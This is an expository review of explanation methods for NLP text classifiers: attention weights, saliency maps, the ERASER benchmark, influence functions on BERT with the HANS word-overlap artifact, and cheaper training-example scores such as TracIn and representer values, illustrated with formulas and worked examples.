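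Serrano and Smith (2019) gave attention an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They ignored the model's earlier layers and measured only whether the attention weights correctly rank the attention layer's own inputs. In models that attend to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text, they set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others and reran the rest of the model. The label stayed the same for roughly 86% to 91% of texts, depending on the data set. The repetition problem explains some of this, since several sentences may each reveal the topic. But they also deleted items in ranked order until the label changed. For 10 of 16 models, ranking by gradients required fewer deletions than ranking by attention on more than half of the texts. Attention still beat a random order in many cases, and they concluded that it is a noisy predictor of importance.

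Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the low correlations but disputed the second test, in which Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. No trained model had produced these new weights. An average film review has 179 weights that combine into a single output, so many combinations can be expected to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one.

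Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments partly support their reply. They trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending elsewhere, and found that the weights could not differ from the originals as much as in the earlier search. They then gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original model's attention and 0.700 with the adversarial attention. The adversarial weights also did much worse than the originals on two of the other three tasks, so the original weights carry information about which words are useful. But another experiment supports the critics, because fixing all attention weights to be equal barely reduced performance on two news data sets (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one). Wiegreffe and Pinter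 agree that attention explains nothing in those cases, since the model does not need it.

The dispute settled less than the papers' titles suggest. Both sides accept that attention weights often disagree with other measures of importance, and Jain and Wallace concede that those other measures are not a true standard either. It seems settled that nobody should assume a model's attention is faithful without testing that model. Whether attention can ever count as an explanation depends on the definition. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) identified one way attention can fail as an explanation, in which the pattern of weights itself carries information to later layers. A model could attend to commas in positive reviews and full stops in negative ones, and the highlights would then fall on punctuation that means nothing to a reader.

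*Order in the Court* (2021) reports a more practical question from Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova, who asked why researchers should worry about attention when methods designed to measure importance already exist. Their point seems right for anyone who wants word scores, but attention is still used as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument and treats attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, though it also checks whether predictions change without the most attended sentences.

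### Scoring highlights against human marks

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built the *ERASER* benchmark to compare such methods on the same data. It combines seven data sets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the correct label. The data sets cover film reviews, medical trial reports and natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, among others. Annotators agreed fairly well about what to mark, with Cohen's κ (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.62 and 0.85 on the six data sets for which DeYoung and colleagues report it.

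Agreement with these marks measures plausibility. For faithfulness, the benchmark uses two differences in the probability that the model gives to its predicted label:

comprehensiveness = P(label | text) − P(label | text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = P(label | text) − P(label | highlighted words only)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose "not" is highlighted in "not good". Removing it lowers the repaired classifier's probability of "negative" from 0.88 to 0.12, so comprehensiveness is 0.76. Keeping only "not" gives a probability of 0.73, so sufficiency is 0.15.

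DeYoung and colleagues scored four ways of ranking words in the same trained models. They measured comprehensiveness after deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, then averaged the results.

| Word scores from | Film reviews: agreement with people | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | NLI: agreement with people | NLI: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
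| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

Attention matched the human marks best on five of the seven data sets, but gradients and LIME both had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven. A developer who picked the method that best matched the human marks would therefore often have picked a less faithful one. LIME's lead calls for some caution, because LIME fits its scores to the effects of deleting words, which comprehensiveness also measures.

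The benchmark has no direct counterpart for training examples. Although people can mark the words in a review that justify the label "negative", they cannot look through 25,000 training reviews and mark the ones from which a particular model learned to predict that label.

### Why word scores spread

One of the better documented reasons highlighted words became the usual explanation is that they usually take little computation to produce. Danilevsky and colleagues point out that most deep learning software includes automatic differentiation, which gives the gradients for any layer in a single call. Attention weights need no additional run of the model. LIME is a popular exception, since it may run the model thousands of times to explain one text.

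The amount of computation required explains only part of the neglect of examples, however. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, call the original influence calculation infeasible for models as large as BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. That is a good reason for the shortage of influence methods. But finding nearest neighbours takes much less computation, because each training text has to go through the model only once, so computation is a poor explanation for the shortage of similarity methods.

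Every paper in Danilevsky and colleagues' feature importance category presented its scores as a saliency map. They attribute the popularity of these maps to their being easy for different kinds of users to understand. They also note that words are easier to interpret than most other features, which may explain why attention was so popular in NLP. Schuff and colleagues likewise name flexibility and intuitiveness as the strengths of feature attribution. These are informed opinions, since nobody appears to have asked researchers why they chose a method. Highlights also suit some tasks better than others. Han and colleagues objected in 2020 that it is unclear what a saliency map means for NLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate.

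Word scores require no training data, which may have helped make them popular, though this is an inference. Su and colleagues note that example-based explanation can't be used when the training data is private. This would matter a great deal to a company explaining a model it bought from someone else. It probably mattered less to the academics who wrote most of these papers, because they usually trained their own classifiers on public data sets.

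The ease of scoring highlights against human marks is an even weaker explanation, at least for the early years. Data sets with marked passages had existed since 2007, but only 12 of the 50 papers in the 2020 survey compared their explanations with any kind of ground truth, while 32 had no evaluation or only an informal one. *ERASER*, a common benchmark, appeared in late 2019, so it may have helped keep researchers using word scores after that but can't have been why they started.

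### How large the gap was

Su and colleagues state that research on interpretable NLP has produced far less work on examples than on features, and cite Keane and Kenny. That survey cannot support the comparison, because its search was not limited to NLP and did not count feature attribution papers. Keane and Kenny ran five searches on Google Scholar in early 2019, checked 1,102 results, selected 379 papers and read 90 in full. They found 34 papers, describing 21 distinct systems, that paired a neural network with a case-based system to explain the network.

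The survey by Danilevsky and colleagues comes closer to measuring the gap. They searched the titles of papers at four NLP conferences for words such as "explainability" and "interpretability", found 107, and kept the 50 that tried to explain how a model reaches its result. Of these, 29 used feature importance, 8 fitted a simpler substitute model, 7 produced rules or programs, 3 used examples, and 3 displayed steps of the derivation. Four of the 8 substitute-model papers, including LIME, also showed their explanations as saliency maps, bringing the total for highlights to 33.

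The ratio of 33 to 3 is large, but a few more papers in the smaller group would change it considerably. The search missed papers without the right word in the title and papers from general machine learning conferences, where Koh and Liang published their work on influence. Each paper also received only one main label, so *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, a 2018 paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues, counts under feature importance because it uses the neighbours to compute word scores.

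Sun and colleagues divide the field differently, into "training-based" methods, "test-based" methods that explain through the input, and hybrids. Their overview table cites 8 training-based works, 42 test-based works and 1 hybrid. Of the 42 test-based works, 25 are on saliency and attention, and the other 17 generate or extract explanations in other ways. That is about three works on saliency and attention for every training-based work, a much smaller gap than in the 2020 survey. But the table lists representative works, and authors who want to illustrate every category tend to over-represent the rare ones. Both surveys support the claim that NLP researchers mostly scored words, but neither gives a reliable figure for how much more often they did so.

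The surveys also disagree about what counts as explanation by training examples, the smaller of the two categories. Danilevsky and colleagues define example-driven explanation as showing instances semantically similar to the input, and do not mention influence on the model. Sun and colleagues include both influence functions and nearest neighbours, and describe both as ways to find the training examples "responsible for" a prediction, though similarity alone does not show that an example was responsible.

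## Influence functions applied to text classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Koh and Liang used influence functions to estimate the effect of retraining a model without a given example, and tested them mainly on images. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) applied them to BERT in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. As far as they knew, they were the first in NLP to compare highlighted words with influential training examples.

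### Deriving the influence function

Let θ be the model's parameters, *L*(*z*, θ) the loss on an example *z*, and *R*(θ) the average loss over the *n* training examples. The goal of training is to find the parameters θ̂ that minimize *R*. At that minimum, the gradient ∇*R*(θ̂) is zero.

Now give one training example *z* a little extra weight ε. Training would then minimise *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ), and the lowest point would shift by some small amount Δ. The gradient must be zero at the new lowest point too:

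∇*R*(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small shift, the gradient of *R* changes in proportion to Δ, and the Hessian *H* gives the proportion. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of *R*. Each entry states how fast the slope for one parameter changes as another parameter increases. Because ∇*R*(θ̂) is zero, the first term is approximately *H*Δ. In the second term, ε is already tiny, so the effect of the shift on ∇*L* is negligible. This leaves *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore

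Δ ≈ −ε *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

The gradient describes how the example pushes on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in their values. The change is small in directions where *R* curves steeply, because moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the other training examples. The same push produces a much larger change where *R* is nearly flat.

The last step multiplies this movement by the slope of the loss on the test input:

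influence of *z* on the test loss = −∇*L*(*z*_test, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

Influence is the estimated change in test loss per unit of weight added to a training example. Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average training loss, so removing one means setting the added weight ε to −1/*n*. The estimated change in test loss is then the influence multiplied by −1/*n*.

A classifier with a single weight, for the word "good", is simple enough to check influence estimates against retraining. Suppose the training set has ten texts that all read "good", eight labelled positive and two labelled negative. Training sets the weight to 1.39, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.8. The gradient of the loss is −0.2 for a text labelled positive and 0.8 for one labelled negative, and the Hessian is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The test input is another "good", which the classifier labels positive.

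| Label of the removed text | Estimated change in weight | Actual change after retraining | Estimated change in test loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.125 | −0.134 | +0.025 | +0.028 |
| Negative | +0.500 | +0.693 | −0.100 | −0.105 |

The estimates have the right sign and order but are too small, because removing one text in ten is too large a change for them to be accurate. With 1,000 texts in the same proportions, the estimated and actual changes in weight would agree to within about 0.3%. All ten texts are identical to the input, so a similarity search could not rank them. Their influences differ in sign, and each negative text has four times the effect of a positive one because the model fits the negative texts worse.

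### What the derivation assumes

Koh and Liang assume that the parameters minimise the training loss, and that this loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning it is bowl-shaped with one lowest point. The derivation requires ∇*R*(θ̂) to be zero and *H* to have an inverse. Convexity also ensures that retraining ends at the same parameters wherever it starts.

Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights meets these conditions, and Koh and Liang's estimates for it closely matched actual retraining on images of digits. They also used it for their one experiment on text, a spam filter trained on the word counts of 4,147 emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% and simulated a person checking emails in order of each email's influence on its own loss. This found the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first or checking at random.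 They did not test whether influential emails explain a particular prediction.

BERT violates both assumptions. Its loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any of them. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed how much the choice of low point can matter. They trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large NLI data set, changing only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test pairs. But on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the runs that used word order lie in separate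 basins of the loss from the runs that didn't. So retraining BERT without a given example has no single result for an influence function to estimate.

### Damping and the LiSSA approximation

Where the loss is not shaped like a bowl, some directions may have negative curvature, and the formula would move the parameters the wrong way. Damping fixes this by replacing *H* with *H* + λ*I*, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. If λ is 0.01, the value Koh and Liang used for a small image network, a curvature of −0.001 becomes 0.009, and the factor that converts a push into a movement changes from −1,000 to 111. In a direction with curvature 0.16, the factor only falls from 6.25 to 5.88. Damping therefore restrains movement mainly where the loss is almost flat. It has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.

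Stopping training early causes a different problem, because ∇*R*(θ̂) is no longer zero. Koh and Liang show that for a model close to a minimum of *R*, this adds roughly the same offset to the parameter change for every training example, so the ranking of examples can still be correct even if the absolute numbers are wrong.

They checked both remedies on a network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.86. However, they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters rather than retraining from scratch, which makes agreement more likely.

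Computing *H*⁻¹ is a separate difficulty. Han and colleagues trained only the last four of BERT's twelve layers and the output layer. These still have nearly 30 million parameters, so *H* would have hundreds of trillions of entries. LiSSA, a method by Naman Agarwal and colleagues, avoids building the matrix. It estimates only the product *u* = *H*⁻¹*v*, where *v* is the gradient of the test loss. It starts with *u*₀ = *v*, draws a random training example or small batch with Hessian *H*ⱼ, and repeats

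*u*ⱼ = *v* + *u*ⱼ₋₁ − *H*ⱼ*u*ⱼ₋₁

When the estimate settles, *Hu* equals *v* on average, so *u* is the required product. In the "good" example, *v* is −0.2 and *H* is 0.16, and the estimates go from −0.20 to −0.37 to −0.51, approaching −1.25. Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without storing the Hessian. The same *u* works for every training example, because each example's influence is −*u* · ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

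Han and colleagues ran this recursion for 2,500 steps with eight training examples per step. Scoring 10,000 training examples for one input took about ten minutes on one graphics card, so they kept their training sets small. They set the damping to 0.003 to make the recursion converge in a reasonable time, so their choice doesn't show that 0.003 gives the most accurate estimates.

### HANS and the word-overlap artifact

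For NLI, Han and colleagues wanted test inputs on which they could guess what the model might be doing wrong. They took them from HANS, a data set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). HANS targets word overlap: a model may assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's own words. Word overlap is an artifact, a pattern in the training data that predicts the label without being a good reason for it.

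McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support this assumption and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could treat them as a special case and keep the general rule.

HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 pairs each. Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half the pairs. Some templates cover word overlap in general, and others cover two narrower cases, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause or phrase within it. BERT was almost always right when the answer was entailment and did far worse than chance when it was not. Crowdworkers scored 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others, so their mistakes did not lean toward entailment.

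### Removing influential examples from BERT's training data

Han and colleagues trained one BERT classifier for sentiment on 10,000 labelled sentences from film reviews, and another for NLI on 10,000 pairs from MNLI. They merged the NLI labels "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment". The classifiers reached 89.6% and 84.6% accuracy on ordinary held-out data. Han and colleagues sought to explain the classifiers' predictions on 50 sentiment sentences and 30 HANS pairs, one from each template.

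They measured each training example's influence on the loss for the model's predicted label, whether or not that label was right, and reversed the sign. A positive score therefore means that removing the example should make the model less confident in its prediction. To test the scores, they removed 1,000 training examples at a time, retrained the model, and recorded the average change in confidence. They repeated this with five random seeds.

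| Training examples removed | Sentiment: change in confidence (points) | NLI: change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Most positively influential 10% | −6.00 (±1.12) | −11.62 (±2.09) |
| Most negatively influential 10% | +0.17 (±0.50) | +2.01 (±1.44) |
| Least influential 10% | −1.30 (±0.54) | +1.01 (±0.97) |
| Random 10% | −1.67 (±0.54) | +0.13 (±1.07) |

Removing the positively influential examples had a much larger effect than removing random ones on both tasks, and Han and colleagues conclude that influence functions work reliably for BERT. The result is evidence that the scores carry information about training, but it is weaker evidence about the few examples a user would see, because 1,000 examples were removed together.

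Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, had studied such groups in logistic regression. They removed between 0.25% and 25% of the data. Influence estimates ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of the effect. So good results for large groups are not surprising where the assumptions hold.

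The random control is also too weak. Examples that support a prediction probably tend to have the predicted label, so removing the top 1,000 would leave the model with fewer examples of that label. Some of the drop in confidence may come from that imbalance. Removing 1,000 random examples with the predicted label would have been a better comparison.

### Comparing saliency maps with influential examples

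Han and colleagues computed the saliency maps as gradient times input. They kept the sign, so a word with a positive score supports the predicted label and a word with a negative score counts against it. They then checked in two ways whether the maps agreed with the influence scores.

One test compared word saliency with influence scores. It used the words with the most positive, most negative and median saliency in each input. For each word, it averaged the influence scores of the training examples that contained the word and whose label matched the model's prediction. If "dreadful" is the main reason for a negative prediction, negative training reviews that contain "dreadful" should have high influence. On sentiment, examples that contained the most positive word did generally have the highest influence. On NLI, the pattern was reversed.

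In the other test, Han and colleagues deleted one of these words from the input, recalculated the influence of all 10,000 training examples, and measured how many of the original top-ranked examples stayed at the top. They expected deleting the most positive word to change the list most, since that word supports the prediction.

| Task | Word deleted | Top 10 retained | Top 20 retained | Top 50 retained | Top 100 retained |
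|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Most negative | 75.6% | 77.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Sentiment | Median | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| Sentiment | Most positive | 65.2% | 68.8% | 71.4% | 72.0% |
| NLI | Most negative | 33.0% | 33.5% | 37.5% | 40.9% |
| NLI | Median | 79.3% | 78.0% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| NLI | Most positive | 46.0% | 48.3% | 49.9% | 54.9% |

The expectation held for sentiment, but for NLI, deleting the most negative word changed the list of influential training examples most. Han and colleagues conclude that explanations by training examples and by highlighted words are consistent for sentiment but could differ greatly for NLI.

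On a milder reading of the NLI figures, the saliency scores did pick out words that mattered to the influence ranking, and the disagreement was about which of them supported the prediction. Deleting either of the two words with extreme saliency scores replaced at least half of the top 10 in the influence ranking, while deleting the word with the median score replaced about a fifth. Gradient times input gives unreliable signs when words interact, as with "good" in the repaired three-word classifier. A different attribution method might have agreed better with influence, but Han and colleagues tested only this one.

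Some of the difference between the two tasks may also come from their inputs rather than from NLI itself. The sentiment inputs were natural sentences like those in the training data, whereas the NLI inputs came from templates designed to make models fail.

### The manager and the secretary

Han and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a pair from HANS. The premise is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary", the hypothesis is "The secretary encouraged the manager", and the model correctly predicts entailment. The saliency map highlights words such as "manager" and "encouraged" in the premise. A model that parsed the passive correctly would use those words, but so would one that only matched words between the premise and the hypothesis.

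Influence functions returned training pairs that seem to have nothing to do with managers or secretaries. These are four of the six that Han and colleagues print:

| Effect on the prediction | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Because you're having fun. | Because you're having fun. | Entailment |
| Supports | Inverse price caps. | Inward caps on price. | Entailment |
| Supports | Do it now, think 'bout it later. | Don't think about it now, just do it. | Entailment |
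| Opposes | H'm, yes, that might be, said John. | Yes, that might be the case, said John. | Non-entailment |

In all six pairs, the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, and in some it also reverses their order, as the test input does. Han and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on word overlap instead of the relation between active and passive sentences.

A search for similar words would not have found these pairs, because they share almost no vocabulary with the input. They resemble it in how their two sentences relate to each other, a kind of likeness that Gentner treats as analogy and that people often miss without help. Han and colleagues knew to look for overlap because McCoy and colleagues had already proposed it, but a user without that hypothesis might see six random sentence pairs.

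Han and colleagues could have tested their interpretation directly by running the model on a reversed hypothesis, "The manager encouraged the secretary", which a model that relies on overlap should also label as entailment. They report no such check, but results from other BERT models support their interpretation. The BERT that McCoy and colleagues evaluated on HANS was right on all the entailed passive pairs and wrong on all the others. The 100 BERTs that McCoy and colleagues trained scored 99% to 100% on the entailed passives and 0% to 4% on the others. This evidence is indirect because those models were trained on all of MNLI with all their layers updated, but the pattern is so stable that Han and colleagues' model probably shared it.

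Retraining experiments also show directly that the training data matter. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to MNLI, BERT performed very well on HANS. In another run, the added pairs included passives that were not entailed but no entailed ones. BERT then got every entailed passive wrong, probably because it had learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. Retraining measures the effect of training data that influence functions only estimate, but these experiments require someone to think of the artifact first.

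### A measure of reliance on an artifact

A model's errors on the many pairs in HANS show its general tendency. Han and colleagues wanted to know how far the model exploited an artifact on a single input. They reasoned that if the model used overlap to make a prediction, the most influential training pairs should have high overlap. This should hold for pairs that opposed the prediction as well as those that supported it, since both affect the prediction.

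For one test input, they plot every training pair by its influence score *x* and by the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. They then fit a curve:

overlap ≈ *ax*² + *bx* + *c*

A positive *a* bends the curve upward at both ends, so overlap is more common among the most influential pairs, whether they support or oppose the prediction. If overlap were irrelevant, *a* should be zero. Influence scores are measured in standard deviations from the mean. With *a* = 0.0033, the squared term adds about 3 percentage points of overlap at three standard deviations and 33 points at ten.

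The same calculation works for negation, using whether a training pair contains a negation. Han and colleagues negated the hypotheses in the entailed HANS pairs to see how two artifacts interact. For example, they changed "the lawyers saw the professor" to "the lawyers did not see the professor".

| Test inputs | Average *a* for overlap (× 10⁻³) | Average *a* for negation (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
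| HANS pairs predicted as entailment | +3.28 | |
| HANS pairs predicted as non-entailment | +3.30 | |
| 50 natural MNLI pairs | +0.65 | |
| Entailed HANS pairs, original | +3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with a negated hypothesis | +0.53 | +0.27 |

Han and colleagues infer that the model relies less on overlap for natural sentences than for HANS sentences. They also think the model recognises overlap even when it predicts non-entailment, and that overlap and negation compete when both are present. The negation result has a simpler partial explanation. Negating the hypothesis adds "did", "not" and "see", none of which is in the premise, so the input has less overlap.

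The nearly equal values for the two predicted labels cast some doubt on the measure. If overlap pushes the model toward entailment, it should matter less when the model predicts the opposite. The coefficient may reflect that the input has high overlap, not how much the overlap contributed to the decision.

Han and colleagues caution that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is "a *necessary* but not *sufficient* condition" for concluding that the model exploited it. Influential examples may share several properties, such as being short or containing common words, and the model may have learned from any of them. The condition may not even be necessary in some cases. When the model learns a pattern from many training examples, each has little influence, and unusual examples without the pattern may rank highest.

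### Must saliency maps fail on NLI?

Han and colleagues claim that saliency maps "will necessarily fail" to explain tasks such as NLI, because the label depends on interactions between words. They are partly right. A score for "manager" cannot show that the word appears in both sentences, so a map of such scores cannot show whether the model relied on word overlap or understood the sentences. Han and colleagues acknowledge that influence scores don't show the interaction either, so a person has to infer it from the retrieved examples.

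But a saliency map that can't express an interaction may still explain something, and the experiments by Han and colleagues show only that two methods disagree. They had no independent standard to show that the saliency map was at fault, and they didn't test whether users could learn from it. In the *ERASER* results, LIME's word scores did better on NLI than on film reviews, both in agreement with human marks and in comprehensiveness. The two data sets differ in length and other respects, so this doesn't prove that highlights suit NLI better, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that they must fail there. By the end of their paper, Han and colleagues say only that influence functions "may be a more suitable approach" for such tasks.

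### Is influence inherently faithful?

Han and colleagues call influence functions "in a sense inherently 'faithful'" because they reveal the training examples most responsible for a prediction. They also call gradient-based saliency maps faithful by construction. Both descriptions can be true even though the methods disagree on NLI, since gradients measure the effect of small changes to the input, while influence functions estimate the effect of changes to the training data. But then neither method is faithful in the full sense of describing how the model reached its prediction. Knowing that a training example gave a parameter its value doesn't by itself show what the model does with that parameter.

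The description "most responsible" fits the definition of influence better than it fits the numbers Han and colleagues computed. The definition compares two trained models, whereas the numbers come from a formula whose assumptions BERT violates, with damping chosen for speed and a randomised estimate of the inverse Hessian. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) later found that influence estimates for neural networks often poorly match the effect of retraining without an example. The estimates are closer to the effect of removing the example while keeping the model near its current parameters and predictions. Bae and colleagues consider this effect useful for finding mislabelled data, but it is not what "most responsible" suggests to a reader.

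The scores also cover only part of BERT's training data. Han and colleagues started with a BERT model pretrained on a very large body of unlabelled text, and they froze its first eight layers when they trained it on sentiment or NLI. Their method ranks only the 10,000 labelled examples against one another. If the model learned to handle the passive mostly from the unlabelled text, the ranking would not show it.

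## Tests of whether the retrieved examples matter to the model, 2018 to 2024

Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes to compute influence scores for one prediction, using a formula whose assumptions BERT violates. By 2020, other researchers had proposed several scores that take less computation. This raised the question of whether the training examples a score ranks highest matter to the model. Each test below checks one thing a good score should do, and a plain search for similar texts can pass several of these tests.

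### Cheaper scores for a training example

Let **f** be the representation of a training example and **g** the gradient of its loss, and let **f**₀ and **g**₀ be the same for the input, using the label that the model predicted. If a positive score means that the example supports the prediction, influence is **g**₀ᵀ*H*⁻¹**g**, where *H* is the Hessian. These are its main rivals:

| Score | Formula |
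|---|---|
| Representation similarity | −‖**f**₀ − **f**‖², or cos(**f**₀, **f**), or **f**₀ · **f** |
| Gradient dot product | **g**₀ · **g** |
| Gradient cosine | cos(**g**₀, **g**) = **g**₀ · **g** / (‖**g**₀‖ ‖**g**‖) |
| Relative influence | cos(*H*^(−1/2)**g**₀, *H*^(−1/2)**g**) |
| Representer value | α **f** · **f**₀, with α = −(1/(2λ*n*)) ∂*L*/∂*s* |
| TracIn | Σₖ ηₖ **g**₀(θₖ) · **g**(θₖ) |

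The gradient dot product is influence without the Hessian. In 2019, Guillaume Charpiat and colleagues interpreted it as the effect of one small training step. A step on an example moves the parameters by −η**g**, where η is the learning rate, and lowers the loss on the input by about η **g**₀ · **g**. Gradient cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so only their directions matter. Relative influence, by Barshan and colleagues, does the same after adjusting for curvature.

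TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, adds up gradient dot products at several checkpoints θₖ from training. It is the only score in the table that uses the training history. The others need only the finished model and labelled texts, so they would also score texts the model had never seen.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, derived the representer value from a network's last layer, which multiplies the representation by a set of weights to get the score *s*. Suppose training adds a penalty of λ times the squared size of these weights. When training has converged, the gradient of the penalty cancels the gradient of the average loss. The weights are then a weighted sum of the training representations, so the model's score for any input is a sum with one term per training example.

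For example, the classifier with a single weight for "good" is trained on eight copies of "good" labelled positive and two labelled negative. With a penalty that brings the weight down to 1, each positive text contributes +0.39 to the score for "good" and each negative text contributes −1.06. These contributions add up to the model's score, 8 × 0.39 − 2 × 1.06 = 1.00.

This decomposition is exact, but it does not give the effect of removing an example. Refitting the classifier without one of the negative texts raises the score by 0.36, not by 1.06, because the model's errors on the other nine texts change too. The decomposition also treats the representations as fixed, although the training examples also shaped them. For a network trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to reproduce the network's outputs. Refitting took less than a minute for an image classifier,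 and the new outputs matched the old ones almost perfectly.

Negative representer values can be informative. In one case, a classifier mistook an antelope for a deer. The training images with the most negative values for "antelope" showed antelopes with other animals but were labeled as the other animals.

### Why badly fitted examples come first

For a linear classifier with two labels, the gradient dot product is the model's error on the input, times its error on the training text, times the dot product of the two texts' word counts. Each error is 1 minus the probability the model gives the label. The sign is negative if the training label differs from the prediction. The three-word classifier gives "not good" a 0.731 probability of being positive, so its error on that input is 0.269.

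| Training text | Label | Error | Dot product of word counts | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | positive | 0.119 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.71 |
| B: not dull | positive | 0.953 | 1 | 0.256 | 0.50 |
| C: not good | positive (an error) | 0.269 | 2 | 0.145 | 1.00 |
| D: dull | negative | 0.119 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dot product ranks B first because the model fits B so badly. Hanawa and colleagues state that, in general, an example outranks a better match if the length of its gradient, multiplied by its cosine with the input's gradient, exceeds the length of the better match's gradient. Here B's gradient has a length of 1.35 and a cosine of 0.50, which gives 0.67, while C's gradient has a length of 0.38.

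In experiments on images, a few training examples with extremely large gradients ranked first for many inputs, regardless of class. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found the same for text. They gave a BERT sentiment classifier each of its own training sentences as an input and checked whether the top-ranked training example was that sentence. It was in every case with cosine similarity between representations, in 95.9% of cases with gradient cosine, and in only 0.01% of cases, or about one sentence out of 6,920, with raw influence or the gradient dot product.

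B's high rank is still correct, because the gradient dot product estimates how a training step on an example would change the model's prediction. Another step on B would raise the weight of "not" and make the classifier more confident that "not good" is positive.

Gradient cosine ranks C first. Hanawa and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, it equals the cosine between the two error vectors times the cosine between the two inputs. With only two labels, the first factor is +1 if the training label matches the prediction and −1 if it does not. So the scores in the last column are just the word-count similarities, and any weights that led the model to classify "not good" as positive would produce the same ranking. The objection that C is not a faithful explanation therefore also applies to gradient cosine, at least for a model this simple.

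### Removing the top-ranked examples

The most direct test is to remove the examples that a score ranks highest, retrain the model, and see whether the prediction changes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did this for BERT classifiers trained on 6,920 film review sentences from the sentiment data set SST and on 10,000 NLI pairs from MNLI. For each of 50 inputs per task, they removed the top 50 or top 500 training examples and measured the average change in the probability of the label originally predicted. They computed the gradient-based scores for the last layer only.

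| Score | Sentiment, 50 removed | Sentiment, 500 removed | NLI, 50 removed | NLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Similarity, Euclidean | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Similarity, cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Similarity, dot product | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 |
| Influence | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
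| Relative influence | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |
| Representer value | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 |

Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that the simple similarity methods are competitive, which fits the sentiment results. On NLI, however, removing 500 examples chosen by influence or gradient dot product lowered the probability considerably more than removing 500 chosen by similarity.

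Users see only a handful of examples, so the results for removing 50 are more relevant to them, but these results are much weaker. Several scores are within one standard deviation (about 0.02) of the random result. On NLI, three of the five gradient-based scores did no better than random removal, while all three similarity measures did better.

It is also unclear why removing 500 sentiment sentences led to such large drops, when Han and colleagues had removed 1,000 of 10,000 examples and found a drop of only 6 percentage points. A weakness of both experiments is the lack of a comparison with removing random examples that had the predicted label.

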